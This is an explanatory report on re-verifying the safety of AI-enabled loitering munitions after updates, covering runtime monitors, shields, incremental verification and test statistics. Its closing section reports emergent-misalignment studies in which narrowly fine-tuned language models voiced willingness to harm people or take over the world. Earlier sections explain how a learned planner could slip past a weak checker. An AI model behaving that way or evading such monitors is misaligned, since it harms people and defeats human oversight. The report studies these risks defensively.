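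For change A, which widens the distance around hospitals from 500 to 1,000 metres, the analysis would be short. The requirement is "no strike within D of a mapped hospital", and the mission file sets D. The links lead to the function that measures the distance and to a few tests with targets just inside and just outside 500 metres. Engineers would rewrite those tests for 1,000 metres and run them again. The change also affects the route planner, which now has less open ground, and the calculation of how much battery the munition needs to reach a safe field, although neither is edited. No link leads to the recogniser, so its evidence about identifying vehicles remains valid.

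Tracing works on ordinary code because a function affects the rest of the program only through the data it passes on and the other functions it starts or alters. These links are called data coupling and control coupling. Developers analyse both, and a good design has few of either.

### Why tracing fails for trained weights

Engineers cannot trace a requirement to a particular weight in the recogniser. When they retrain it on pictures of tanks covered in tyres, the training can adjust weights throughout the network, and most of those weights help to calculate the score for every picture. Suppose the recogniser labels a vehicle a tank when its score is above zero, and a civilian lorry scores −0.02. If thousands of tiny adjustments together add 0.03 to that lorry's score, the munition will treat it as a tank, although nobody meant to change how the recogniser classifies lorries.

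Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) note in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* that programmers often edit a small part of a large program, while most updates to a network alter the weights across one or many layers. A change impact analysis of a retrained recogniser would therefore be correct but of little use, because it would list every test the recogniser had passed as affected.

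Aviation has not settled how to handle this either. *GURU* (2026), which proposes a system of AI agents for high-stakes engineering work, describes the joint standard for learned components from the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE as still in development. Tracing still works one level up, where the whole recogniser counts as a single item with defined inputs and outputs.

### Dividing the argument between the parts

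Assume-guarantee reasoning builds on those defined inputs and outputs. For each part, engineers write down an assumption A about its surroundings and a guarantee G that the part meets whenever A holds. They check each part separately, then check that every assumption follows from the guarantees of other parts or from conditions that someone can confirm before launch. The table shows this for the munition, with invented figures.

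| Part | Assumes (A) | Guarantees (G) |
|---|---|---|
| Flight control | Wind below 15 m/s; navigation accurate to 10 m | Height of 300 to 600 m while searching; little camera shake; impact within 5 m of the aim point |
| Recogniser | Daylight; height of 300 to 600 m; little camera shake | Target located to within 15 m; at most one civilian vehicle in 1,000 labelled a tank |
| Rule layer | Complete hospital map; total position error of at most 30 m | No strike within 1,000 m of a mapped hospital |

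The errors of 10, 15 and 5 metres add up to at most 30 metres. The rule layer therefore blocks every target whose measured position is less than 1,030 metres from a mapped hospital. If all the assumptions hold, the munition cannot strike within 1,000 metres of one.

An updated recogniser fits into this argument if it assumes no more than the old one and guarantees at least as much. Engineers then check it against its own assumptions and guarantees and keep the existing proofs about the rule layer and flight control. If the new recogniser locates targets only to within 25 metres, the total error rises to 40 metres, and engineers must either reject it or have the rule layer block targets out to 1,040 metres. The method would also expose the battery update that made the munition fly lower and shake more, because flight control would no longer meet the guarantee that the unedited recogniser depends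 on.

Change B needs a new guarantee about hostile intent, and engineers then have to recheck the rule layer, which relies on it. Change C adds a new part, the radio link to an operator. Its guarantee might be that the munition receives no valid approval unless a named person sent it.

*Learning to Formulate* (2026), a paper on designing computing hardware for AI, gives a theorem on when designers can reuse an old proof. They can do so if nothing the proof depends on has changed, provided that they have recorded every dependency, rechecked everything affected, and avoided circular proofs. In a five-step design for matrix multiplication, reusing proofs cut the queries to the proof software at the fifth step from 92 to 27 and made checking about 2.5 times as fast.

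The parts of a munition can easily depend on each other in a loop. If flight control steers by the recogniser's output, how steady the camera is depends on the recogniser, which works only if the camera is steady. Engineers can break this loop by proving that flight control limits camera shake for any steering input, including a wrong one.

It is harder to record everything a learned component depends on, because nobody can list everything about a picture that affects the result. A tank covered in tyres, for example, satisfies every assumption in the recogniser's row, but the recogniser may still fail to identify it. The one-in-1,000 figure is an estimate from tests, so any argument that uses it is only as reliable as those tests. The hospital guarantee is more reliable because it uses only one number from the recogniser, the position error, which engineers can check against surveyed targets.

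### Letting a verified part take over from an unverified one

Engineers can support some serious claims without relying on the learned component. In the Simplex architecture, an unverified controller runs the system while a monitor checks that the system stays within safe limits. If the system approaches those limits, the monitor switches control to a simple fallback controller that engineers have verified. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) recounts that control engineers first proposed the design for trying out new controllers and for updating control systems while they ran. The design therefore suits a weapon that receives updates.

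Engineers cannot yet completely verify realistic learned systems, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). The paper gives the Simplex layer the narrower purpose of letting the learned controller act only while the assumptions behind its safety hold.

In the munition, the unverified controller would include the recogniser and the software that plans routes and dives, and the monitor would compare position, height, speed and time with proven limits. The munition is guaranteed to stay inside the safe region whatever the unverified controller does, provided that it starts there, the monitor measures its state accurately enough, the switch happens in time, and the munition moves as the engineers' model predicts.

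The unverified controller can operate only where the fallback can provably recover, as Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, a paper on mobile robots. They enlarge this area by switching between several fallback controllers to suit the situation. A munition could similarly have one fallback for calm air and another for strong wind, but engineers would have to verify both, and the switching between them.

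Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft paper of theory without experiments, work out when engineers can replace the learned part without redoing the safety argument. They need three things:

- Before each decision, a checker calculates a set of actions that are safe in every state the system might be in.
- The learned part has no other route to the controls.
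- A verified fallback takes over whenever the learned part proposes an action outside the set.

The probability that the system breaks its safety rule during a run is then at most Γ + Σεₜ + η. Γ is the chance that the true state ever falls outside the range estimated from the sensors, εₜ is the chance that the checker gets the set wrong at step t, and η covers the remaining uncertainty in the fallback and the design-time proof. If the checker uses a fixed calculation with no random sampling, engineers can make every εₜ zero. With Γ at 0.1% and η at 0.05%, the bound is then 0.15% per flight, whether the planner is the old one, a retrained one or even one written by an enemy. A worse planner would only trigger the fallback more often.

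This is a strong reason to keep the learned part outside the safety argument, though Wan and colleagues leave open how to calculate the safe set, which may be the hardest task for a weapon. They also show that a common kind of checker does not qualify. Suppose a checker tests each proposal separately and wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe ones, with independent errors. If every proposal is unsafe and the planner keeps trying until one passes, the chance that one gets through is 40% within ten tries and 92% within 50. An update to the planner could therefore increase the danger even if the checker stays the same. For example, if retraining makes the planner try ten targets instead of two, the chance rises from about 10% to 40%. Skipping the check whenever the learned part reports high confidence would be worse still, because the learned part could then bypass the checker.

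### Shields and the models behind them

Shielding applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to calculate a shield in advance from a safety rule and a simplified model of the surroundings. The method treats the problem as a game against the surroundings. The shield permits only actions after which the system can still avoid breaking the rule, whichever moves allowed by the model the surroundings make. In the paper's example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge.

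The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe action that the learner has chosen. The guarantee holds during both training and use, and it does not depend on the learner's internal workings, so retraining leaves it intact. However, it depends on the model, which must allow for everything the real surroundings can do. If the model for the munition includes winds up to 15 metres per second, the shield will turn the munition early enough to keep it inside the mission area in any such wind, but the proof does not apply in a wind of 20 metres per second.

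*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises existing shields for treating the model as fixed and correct. It proposes software that detects a broken assumption during operation, repairs the specification and builds a new shield. The software also gives a readable explanation of which assumptions or guarantees it weakened. In a weapon, weakening a guarantee in flight could loosen the rules without anyone's approval. Detection would still be useful if it triggered the fallback and engineers on the ground made the repair.

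An enemy can also attack the measurements the monitor relies on. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), on the control of radio networks, discusses earlier guarantees for monitors with random errors at known rates, but says its authors know of no earlier work on deliberate corruption of the monitor's inputs in this architecture. If a false satellite signal shifts the munition's measured position by 500 metres, every no-strike circle is in effect 500 metres out of place, and the monitor detects no violation.

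As with the camera and the hospital map, a second sensor helps only if it fails in different ways from the first. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies the architecture to perception, warns that duplicate learned components tend to share faults, and favours using different algorithms or kinds of sensor. Shared faults can also affect a whole fleet. *GURU* reports that in nuclear plants, the main concern about shared faults is a software fault present in every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs. If an army loads one update onto 400 munitions, any new mistake in the update will be in all 400.

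### What a munition can safely fall back to

A car can often stop at the roadside, but the munition has to keep flying on a limited battery with explosives on board. Breaking off an attack and climbing away protects people near the target, but the munition still has to come down somewhere. A crash in an empty field may leave a live warhead for a farmer to find, and self-destruction in the air scatters fragments. The munition can return to its owners only if they are within range and it can land safely.

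The fallback therefore has to be a sequence, such as circling for new instructions, flying to a chosen disposal area, and disarming or destroying the warhead there. Engineers have to prove that the munition can complete the sequence from any point where the sequence may start. Suppose the battery can carry the munition 12 kilometres in still air at 30 metres per second. Against a headwind of 15 metres per second, the same charge carries it only 6 kilometres, so the monitor has to end the search much earlier.

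A munition cannot break off its attack in the last part of a dive. Suppose it dives almost vertically at 60 metres per second, needs 80 metres of height to pull out, and takes half a second, or 30 metres, to detect a problem and react. If a problem arises below 110 metres, less than two seconds before impact, no monitor can prevent the crash. Engineers can prove that an abort works above that height, but not if a bus appears below it. If a retrained recogniser takes half a second longer to detect the bus, the minimum height for an abort rises to 140 metres. So the safety argument may still assume a response time for the learned part, even if most of the argument doesn't depend on that part.

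Some weapons may have no safe fallback. A system that defends a ship against missiles can hold fire, but then a missile may hit the ship. The proof by Wan and colleagues could still bound the chance that such a system fires outside its permitted set, but it could not guarantee the crew's safety, because that part of the theorem requires a safe fallback.

### Keeping the assurance case up to date

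An assurance case links a claim, such as "no strike within 1,000 metres of a mapped hospital", to the proofs, tests and procedures that support it. It is more useful as a database than as a long document written before approval and then left in a file. In the database, each claim has links to its evidence, its assumptions and the software version it applies to. When engineers install a new recogniser, they can find every claim that depends on tests of the old one and mark it as unconfirmed. The claim that the munition loses its authority to attack after 40 minutes would keep its status.

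Evidence from service can weaken a claim even when nobody has changed the weapon. Suppose the case assumes that at most one flight in 20 takes place over snow, but the January flight logs show one in four. Engineers should mark the error rate as unconfirmed for winter, and commanders should avoid flights over snow until testers have new results. Software can make some of these comparisons, such as checking the recorded height and wind against the limits in the table. It can check only written assumptions, so engineers also need to investigate failures that occur while every listed assumption holds, as with the tyres.

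Even after engineers update the case, the approval may no longer apply. An official who accepted version 12 of the software accepted the argument as it stood then. If engineers have since replaced half the evidence, the official needs to see which claims changed and which risks increased, even if every claim in the database again has some support. Otherwise the case can drift through a series of small changes, like the repeatedly updated error rate in the theatre reviews example.

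### Reusing proofs about the network itself

Researchers have also tried to reduce the computation needed to prove that an updated network has a given property. Ugare and colleagues built IVAN, a tool for networks made of ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. A verification program first calculates rough limits on what the network can output. If these are too loose to prove the property, it picks a neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's input is positive and one where it is negative. It keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found an input that breaks the property.

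The splits form a tree. After an update, IVAN starts from a trimmed version of the old tree and favours the splits that worked well before. In a small worked example, this reduces the cases the program has to analyse from nine to three.

IVAN's tests covered networks of 300 to 9,508 neurons. Most of them classified small images, such as handwritten digits, and the property to be proved was local robustness, which means the label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Others helped aircraft avoid collisions, and their properties covered whole ranges of inputs. The updates stored the networks' weights with less numerical precision. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as a fresh proof for the image networks and 3.8 times as fast for the aircraft networks. The largest speedup was 43-fold, from 75.5 seconds to 1.7.

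IVAN's speed advantage shrank as the updates grew. When the team randomly changed every weight in the image networks by 2%, IVAN was 1.3 to 2 times as fast as verifying from scratch. With a 10% change, it was slower on four of the five networks. Ugare and colleagues argue that practical updates such as fine-tuning usually change a network less overall than even the 2% test did. They did not test retraining for a new kind of target, so it is uncertain how an update for disguised tanks would compare.

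IVAN uses the old proof to decide which cases to examine, but it analyses those cases on the new network, so its conclusion is as sound as a fresh proof. Reusing the old proof saves computing time, which might matter when the enemy changes disguise every few days, but an authority still cannot accept the new network based on the old proof alone.

Later work has made the search quicker, mainly for updates that turn out to be bad. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that first checks the cases most likely to contain a failure. On 1,445 problems derived from 15 altered networks, the tool beat IVAN when the property failed and matched it when the property held. An army could use this to reject a bad update sooner.

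Two studies from 2026 reuse work between questions about one unchanged network. One of them, *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), achieves speed-ups of up to 1.9 times by storing combinations of neuron states that an earlier proof ruled out. These combinations stay ruled out if the new question is a narrower version of the old one, which is similar to a tightening change.

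In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026), Das, Ugare and colleagues tested an older method of reusing proofs on networks of 1,400 to 8,448 neurons. Reuse made verification up to 1.91 times as fast in some cases and up to 14% slower in others. It generally worked better on networks trained for provable robustness. That is a reason to consider such training for a network that engineers expect to verify often, although the study did not test whether the advantage lasts after an update.

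Neural network verification is an active field. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams competed on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. But the networks in these studies of reuse are small, and a network that recognises vehicles in aerial video would probably be far larger.

Engineers can also compare the old and new networks directly. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) seeks to prove that a pruned and retrained network behaves like the original over large parts of the input space, not only near selected examples. Such a proof could let an army keep much of its evidence after an update that only makes the recogniser smaller or faster. But an update to recognise disguised tanks has to change some of the answers, so engineers would need to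 specify exactly where the two versions may differ, and "pictures of tanks covered in tyres" is too vague.

### Distinction and the limits of proof

The main objection to relying on proofs for weapons is a similar difficulty. Distinction, the duty to attack only military targets, has no formal specification. A proof requires an exact statement of the property to be proved, and nobody can define in terms of pixels what makes a vehicle military or a crew's intention hostile. A proof of local robustness can show that slightly different lighting will not change the label from "lorry" to "tank", but not that "lorry" was the right label.

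Part of the problem would remain even with a perfect definition. Wan and colleagues consider two situations that look alike to the sensors but require different decisions, such as a tank crew preparing to fire and one preparing to surrender. Let α be the chance that the checker allows a strike on the surrendering crew, β the chance that it blocks a strike on the hostile one, and δ a measure of how well the available data distinguish the two, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. For any checker using the same data, α + β + δ is at least 1. If δ is 0.1 and the checker must allow 90% of strikes on hostile crews, it will also allow at least 80% of strikes on surrendering ones. Designers can exclude one of the situations before launch, limit the munition to actions that are acceptable in both (such as continuing to watch), or use the fallback.

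The reply to the objection is that other important requirements do have exact forms. With a suitable model of the munition, engineers can try to prove that:

- it never dives at a point outside the mission area;
- it loses its authority to attack when the mission time runs out;
- it breaks off within half a second of receiving an abort order, at any height from which it can still pull out;
- under change C, it never leaves the waiting state to attack without a valid approval.

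None of these claims requires a definition of a tank, so retraining the recogniser leaves the proofs intact, provided that it still meets any limits on timing and position error that they assume. While the proofs hold, even a bad recogniser cannot send the munition into the next town or keep it attacking after the mission ends.

But a munition that meets all four requirements can still destroy a civilian bus in the middle of its mission area, so a lawyer who learns that every proof survived an update still knows very little about whether the munition can distinguish civilian objects from military ones.

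## How much testing must be repeated: the statistics

A proof cannot establish how often the munition mistakes a lorry for a tank, so the army has to estimate this rate by testing. After an update, it must decide how many of the earlier tests to repeat. The number depends on how rare a failure it wants to rule out and how closely the new version resembles the old one.

### The number of trials a claim needs

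Suppose a trial is one flight over a realistic mix of vehicles, and the munition fails if it attacks a wrong target or ignores a tank that it should have attacked. If it fails with probability p on each flight, it completes n independent flights without failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p choose n so that a munition with a failure rate of p would pass at most 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives:

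n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

| Claim: failure rate below | Failure-free trials needed | Time at ten flights a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 30 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 300 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | About eight years |

The number of failure-free flights needed is roughly 3 divided by p, so a claim ten times as strong needs ten times as many flights. A good munition can also fail the test by chance. If its true failure rate is 0.1%, it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 flights. A test plan that allows one failure needs 473 flights to support the 1% claim.

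The formula applies only if the trials are independent and take place in conditions like those in which the weapon will be used. Suppose testers count 300 successes from 30 flights, each of which passed ten similar vehicles in the same light. In the worst case, these amount to 30 independent trials, which rule out only failure rates above 9.5%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako, 2022) points out that assessors cannot be certain their tests are independent, and shows how to include that doubt in the reliability claim.

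### Giving old trials partial weight

Suppose the army has 2,995 failure-free flights with the old version, and engineers retrain the recogniser to identify tanks covered in tyres. If the old flights count fully, the army has to do little more than check that the update loaded correctly before it can again claim a failure rate below 0.1%. If they count for nothing, it has to fly for another 300 days. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises the common practice of choosing one of these extremes, because full reuse can make people overconfident and discarding everything wastes useful evidence.

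Assessors can use Bayesian statistics to give the old trials partial weight. They start with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what they believe about the failure rate x before testing. They multiply it by (1 − x)ⁿ, the probability of n failure-free trials, and rescale the result to get their updated belief. To discount the old trials, they can raise the factor that comes from those trials to a power w between 0 and 1, so that each old trial counts as a fraction w of a new one. Statisticians call this method a power prior.

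With a weight of 0.5, the 2,995 old flights are worth 1,497.5 new ones. The army needs 1,498 more, or 150 days of flying. (A prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely would save one flight, which this example ignores.)

| Weight of each old trial | New failure-free trials needed for the 0.1% claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 1,498 |
| 0.1 | 2,696 |
| 0 | 2,995 |

The weight is hard to justify. Suppose the army picks a weight of 0.9 and flies 300 times without a failure. A retrained munition that fails on 0.5% of flights, five times the claimed limit, would produce that result 22% of the time, so the 300 flights cannot confirm that 0.9 was the right weight. Several thousand flights could confirm it, but the army chose the weight to avoid flying that many.

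Engineers can inform the choice of weight by examining what they changed and comparing the two versions' answers on stored images, but someone still has to turn that comparison into a number. They should record the weight and their reasons for it before the new trials start, because afterwards they may be tempted to choose whatever weight lets the update pass.

A single weight for the whole weapon would also be too crude. After change B, for example, the old flights could keep nearly full weight for a claim about vehicle types but would need zero weight for a claim about hostile intent.

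### Looking for the worst case

Software reliability researchers, including Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop and Xingyu Zhao, have developed a more cautious approach called conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors can rarely justify a complete prior, so they state only a few beliefs they can defend. They then find the prior that fits those beliefs but gives the least confidence in the system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes how researchers have applied this to a system that replaces an older one and to one that moves to a new environment.

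Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving with its software unchanged. The assessor is 80% sure, for each season, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000, and 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. The assessor wants to show that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the reported worst-case confidence in that claim is 84.4% with no winter evidence and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, or roughly one summer scenario for every eight winter ones.

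Old evidence helps so little here because it cannot reduce the assessor's doubt about the change itself. The table shows one prior that fits all three beliefs and how the evidence alters it.

| Possibility | Before any driving | After 1,000 winter and 200 summer successes |
|---|---|---|
| The car fails once in 10,000 scenarios in both seasons | 70% | 84.7% |
| It never fails in winter, but fails slightly more than once in 1,000 in summer | 10% | 11.2% |
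| It fails slightly more than once in 1,000 in both seasons | 10% | 4.1% |
| It always fails in winter, but only once in 10,000 in summer | 10% | 0% |

Winter successes make it much less likely that the car is unsafe in both seasons, but they give no information about whether a car that is safe in winter is also safe in summer. The 10% doubt about the change allows for a car that is safe only in winter. If the assessor were 99% sure that summer was no worse, the four starting probabilities could be 79%, 1%, 19% and 1%, and the same driving record would give 91.5% confidence instead of 84.7%.

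The table also suggests that the published worst case of 89.9% is too high, because a worst case cannot be better than the result for any permitted prior. The figure could be right only if the calculation used a condition that the paper does not state. The estimate of 120 scenarios is therefore rough at best.

The 90% belief has some support, since 14% of winter scenarios were adverse compared with 9% of summer ones, but it can't be calculated from those percentages. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. A claim of "no worse" would be harder to defend for a retrained recogniser than for a change of season, because retraining can alter the answer on any image.

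A commander may care less about the failure rate than about whether the next 400 flights will go well. At a failure rate of 0.1% per flight, the chance of at least one failure among them is 33%. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive worst-case probabilities that software will run without failure for a given future period.

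### Why average accuracy hides regressions

Image tests are much cheaper to repeat than flights, because a computer can run the new recogniser on every stored image overnight. But the usual summary of the results, average accuracy, can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose an update reduces the errors on 10,000 test images from 100 to 80:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
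| Old version right | 9,850 | 50 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 |

Accuracy has risen from 99.0% to 99.2%, but 50 of the new version's 80 errors are regressions, on images that the old version got right. The improvement is also uncertain. Only the new version got 70 images right, and only the old version got 50 right. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

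The regressions may also be concentrated in one type of image. Suppose 500 of the images show breakdown trucks, and errors on these rise from two to 40 while errors on everything else fall from 98 to 40. The total still drops to 80, although the munition now misidentifies 8% of breakdown trucks instead of 0.4%. An officer who had learned to trust the old version near a repair depot could not tell this from the total.

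Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) call such cases negative flips in *Positive-Congruent Training*, and argue that reducing them can matter as much in practice as reducing the overall error rate. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), some developers set a limit, which may be zero, on the share of negative flips when they train a new model. The trial formula also applies here. To claim with 95% confidence that an update breaks fewer than 0.1% of the cases that used to work, testers need 2,995 representative images that the old version got right, and the new version must get every one right.

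An update can also make a model easier to deceive without making it less accurate on ordinary images. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) treats this as a separate kind of regression. To detect it, testers have to compare the old and new versions on images altered to fool a model.

### Choosing which tests to repeat

Engineers can use trace links to select the tests for an edited function, but for a retrained network the links lead to every test. Since they can rerun all the stored images anyway, the real choice is which flights to repeat. A sensible selection would include:

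- flights that resemble the stored images on which the two versions disagree;
- every situation that caused a failure or near miss in earlier tests or in service;
- situations in which a mistake would be worst, such as a bus or ambulance near a tank;
- situations in which small changes in light, angle or distance alter the answer;
- a random sample of ordinary flights, in case the update broke something that nobody thought to check.

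Testers also have to consider combinations of conditions. Ten conditions with three settings each, such as weather that is clear, rainy or snowy, have 59,049 combinations. About 15 well-chosen flights can include every pair of settings, but they could still miss a failure that occurs only when three particular settings are combined.

Analysis before flight can show that more tests are needed. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a team that studied how an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network might become unsafe. The aircraft had already gone through the mandatory safety processes, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight test procedures.

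Testers should not put the results of deliberately difficult flights into the trial formula, because only the random sample supports a claim about the failure rate in ordinary use. A munition that fails on 5% of the difficult flights may fail far less often in ordinary use. Passing 299 of them is good evidence about those situations, but it does not show a failure rate below 1% in use.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls for an impact and risk assessment of each change, a plan for verifying the system again, and test specifications. It also notes that several versions may operate at once while an update spreads through a fleet. An army that updates 200 of its 400 munitions may need to test how the old and new versions behave together, for example whether a munition running each version would attack the same tank.

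### What simulation can add

The guidebook estimates that an autonomous system could meet billions or even trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, traffic and enemy action. Testers can explore far more of these in simulation than in flight. Software can automatically vary the lighting, terrain and sensor noise, then repeat the same scenes with the old and new versions. Search programs can find the conditions in which the munition's behaviour changes abruptly, and testers can then fly real munitions in those conditions.

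Every simulated flight shares the simulator's mistakes. Suppose the new version completes 29,956 simulated flights without a failure, enough to claim a failure rate below 0.01%. If the simulator leaves out a kind of mud that covers vehicles on 1% of real flights, the munition could fail on all of those flights. Its real failure rate would then be at least 1%, a hundred times the claimed limit, and another million simulated flights would not reveal the problem.

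Testers can look for such errors by simulating flights that have already taken place and comparing the results. They may need to do this again after retraining, because the new recogniser might rely on a detail that the old one ignored and the simulator draws badly. For example, it might use the texture of rubber to recognise tyres.

### An enemy who adapts

An intelligent enemy can make conditions in use differ from those in testing. Suppose the munition always fails against tanks covered in tyres and never fails otherwise, and such tanks appear on 0.1% of test flights. Its failure rate in testing is then 0.1%. Once the enemy notices, it can put tyres on its tanks wherever the munition flies, and the failure rate could rise to nearly 100% without any change to the weapon. The 0.1% estimate was correct for the mix of targets in the tests, and more flights over that mix would only have made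 it more precise.

Failures also stop being independent, because enemy crews copy whatever worked. If the enemy changes its disguises every month, a 300-day test programme will produce evidence about disguises the enemy no longer uses. Testers can reduce the problem by reporting results for each disguise separately instead of as an average, and by using red teams, which play the enemy and try to make the weapon fail. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires tests against "adaptive adversaries", but a Pentagon guidebook warns that testers' assumptions about an adversary may not fully represent real threats. A claim such as "below 0.1%" should therefore state which countermeasures it covers, and since when.

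### What American test guidance asks for

In 2023 the Pentagon revised the directive to require that tests "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon functions as intended, rather than "ensure" that it does. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, called this a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no finite number of trials can guarantee the result of the next one. But the directive does not specify how much confidence is sufficient, or for what failure rate.

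The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, a manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems that took effect in December 2024, gives more detailed rules for operational testers. Programme managers must decide in advance what will trigger new operational tests after fielding. Test plans must specify when and how often engineers train each model, which regression tests follow, and how any change in performance relates to earlier testing. Testers must automate regression tests as far as possible and support returning to an earlier version if the new one causes problems.

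The manual also requires an independent set of test data that the developers never see. This matters more with each update, because developers who repeatedly check their work against the same images will gradually fit the recogniser to them. The set should grow over time and include unfamiliar examples. The manual notes that training on the same data more than once can produce different models, so an army cannot assume that one model's test results apply to another trained on the same data.

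The manual leaves the hardest decisions to each programme, because it sets no minimum number of trials and no weight for old results. It does suggest measuring how closely the test data match the operational environment, which could help a programme choose that weight. It focuses on supervised learning, in which people label the training examples, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI. Its procedures would therefore cover most recognisers, but not a language model that planned the munition's missions.

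The September 2025 guidebook is newer but only advisory. It says complete testing before fielding is often impossible, partly because many of the most serious failures are very rare. It recommends continued testing in service, with monitoring, realistic scenarios and red teams, but warns that excessive or outdated tests can delay useful changes. For tests of the AI models themselves, it refers readers to a companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

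Flights in service could eventually supply thousands of trials, more than any test range could run. But a loitering munition destroys itself when it attacks, and without a radio link it sends back no pictures of what it hit. If the army counts every flight without a reported mistake as a success, it will underestimate the failure rate, especially where nobody is left to report mistakes.

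## What experiments show about changing learned behaviour

Testers can measure how much damage an update has done, but engineers want to know beforehand which kind of update is likely to go well. They can train a learned component further on new examples, edit its weights directly, or give it the rule as an input each time it makes a decision. Most published experiments use language models, so the results apply more to a language model that plans the munition's missions than to the recogniser, which sorts camera images and reads no text.

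### Retraining without forgetting

The best-known risk of fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples, is that a model forgets older skills as it learns new ones. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) gives a fairly reassuring military example. Its developers took a language model small enough to run without a network connection and fine-tuned it on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. The fine-tuned model matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on most of their military tests. On six public benchmarks, which cover subjects such as science, mathematics and following instructions, it showed no statistically significant drop from the original model, except in school mathematics when it had little time to reason.

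Training on a large amount of military text therefore doesn't necessarily destroy general skills. But these average scores can hide regressions like those on the breakdown trucks, and none of the six benchmarks tests whether the model can apply a rule of engagement. The training also mainly added knowledge, whereas a rule change reverses something the model has already learned.

### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

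Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that the new examples don't cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, to answer programming requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes expressed a willingness to harm people or a wish to take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that its measured frequency depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found it in about 20% of answers to eight questions picked for their interesting results, but in only 6% of answers to 48 questions chosen beforehand.

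Training on material other than insecure code can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Wrong advice in each field made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice on the same questions did not. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on a reasoning model when the scoring software rewarded wrong answers. An army could accidentally do the same if it trained a mission planner in simulation with scoring software that gave points for strikes that the rules forbid.

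Studies differ on how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 openly available models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code by having both complete 240 unfinished sentences. One sentence was about being betrayed by someone the speaker had trusted. In the completions from the largest model, the speaker ended the friendship when the training code was secure, but took a gun and went after the person when it was insecure. Only two of the 12 models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly worse in both training runs. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports the effect in every model and field it tested, at rates between 16.67% and 35%.

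The training data probably explain much of the difference. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) trained one seven-billion-parameter model on four kinds of harmful data. After training on insecure code, 4% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 20% to 26% after training on harmful medical, legal or security advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice raised the rate from zero to 40.7% and lowered the model's score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. A model that stays aligned after training on insecure code may therefore still become misaligned after training on other data.

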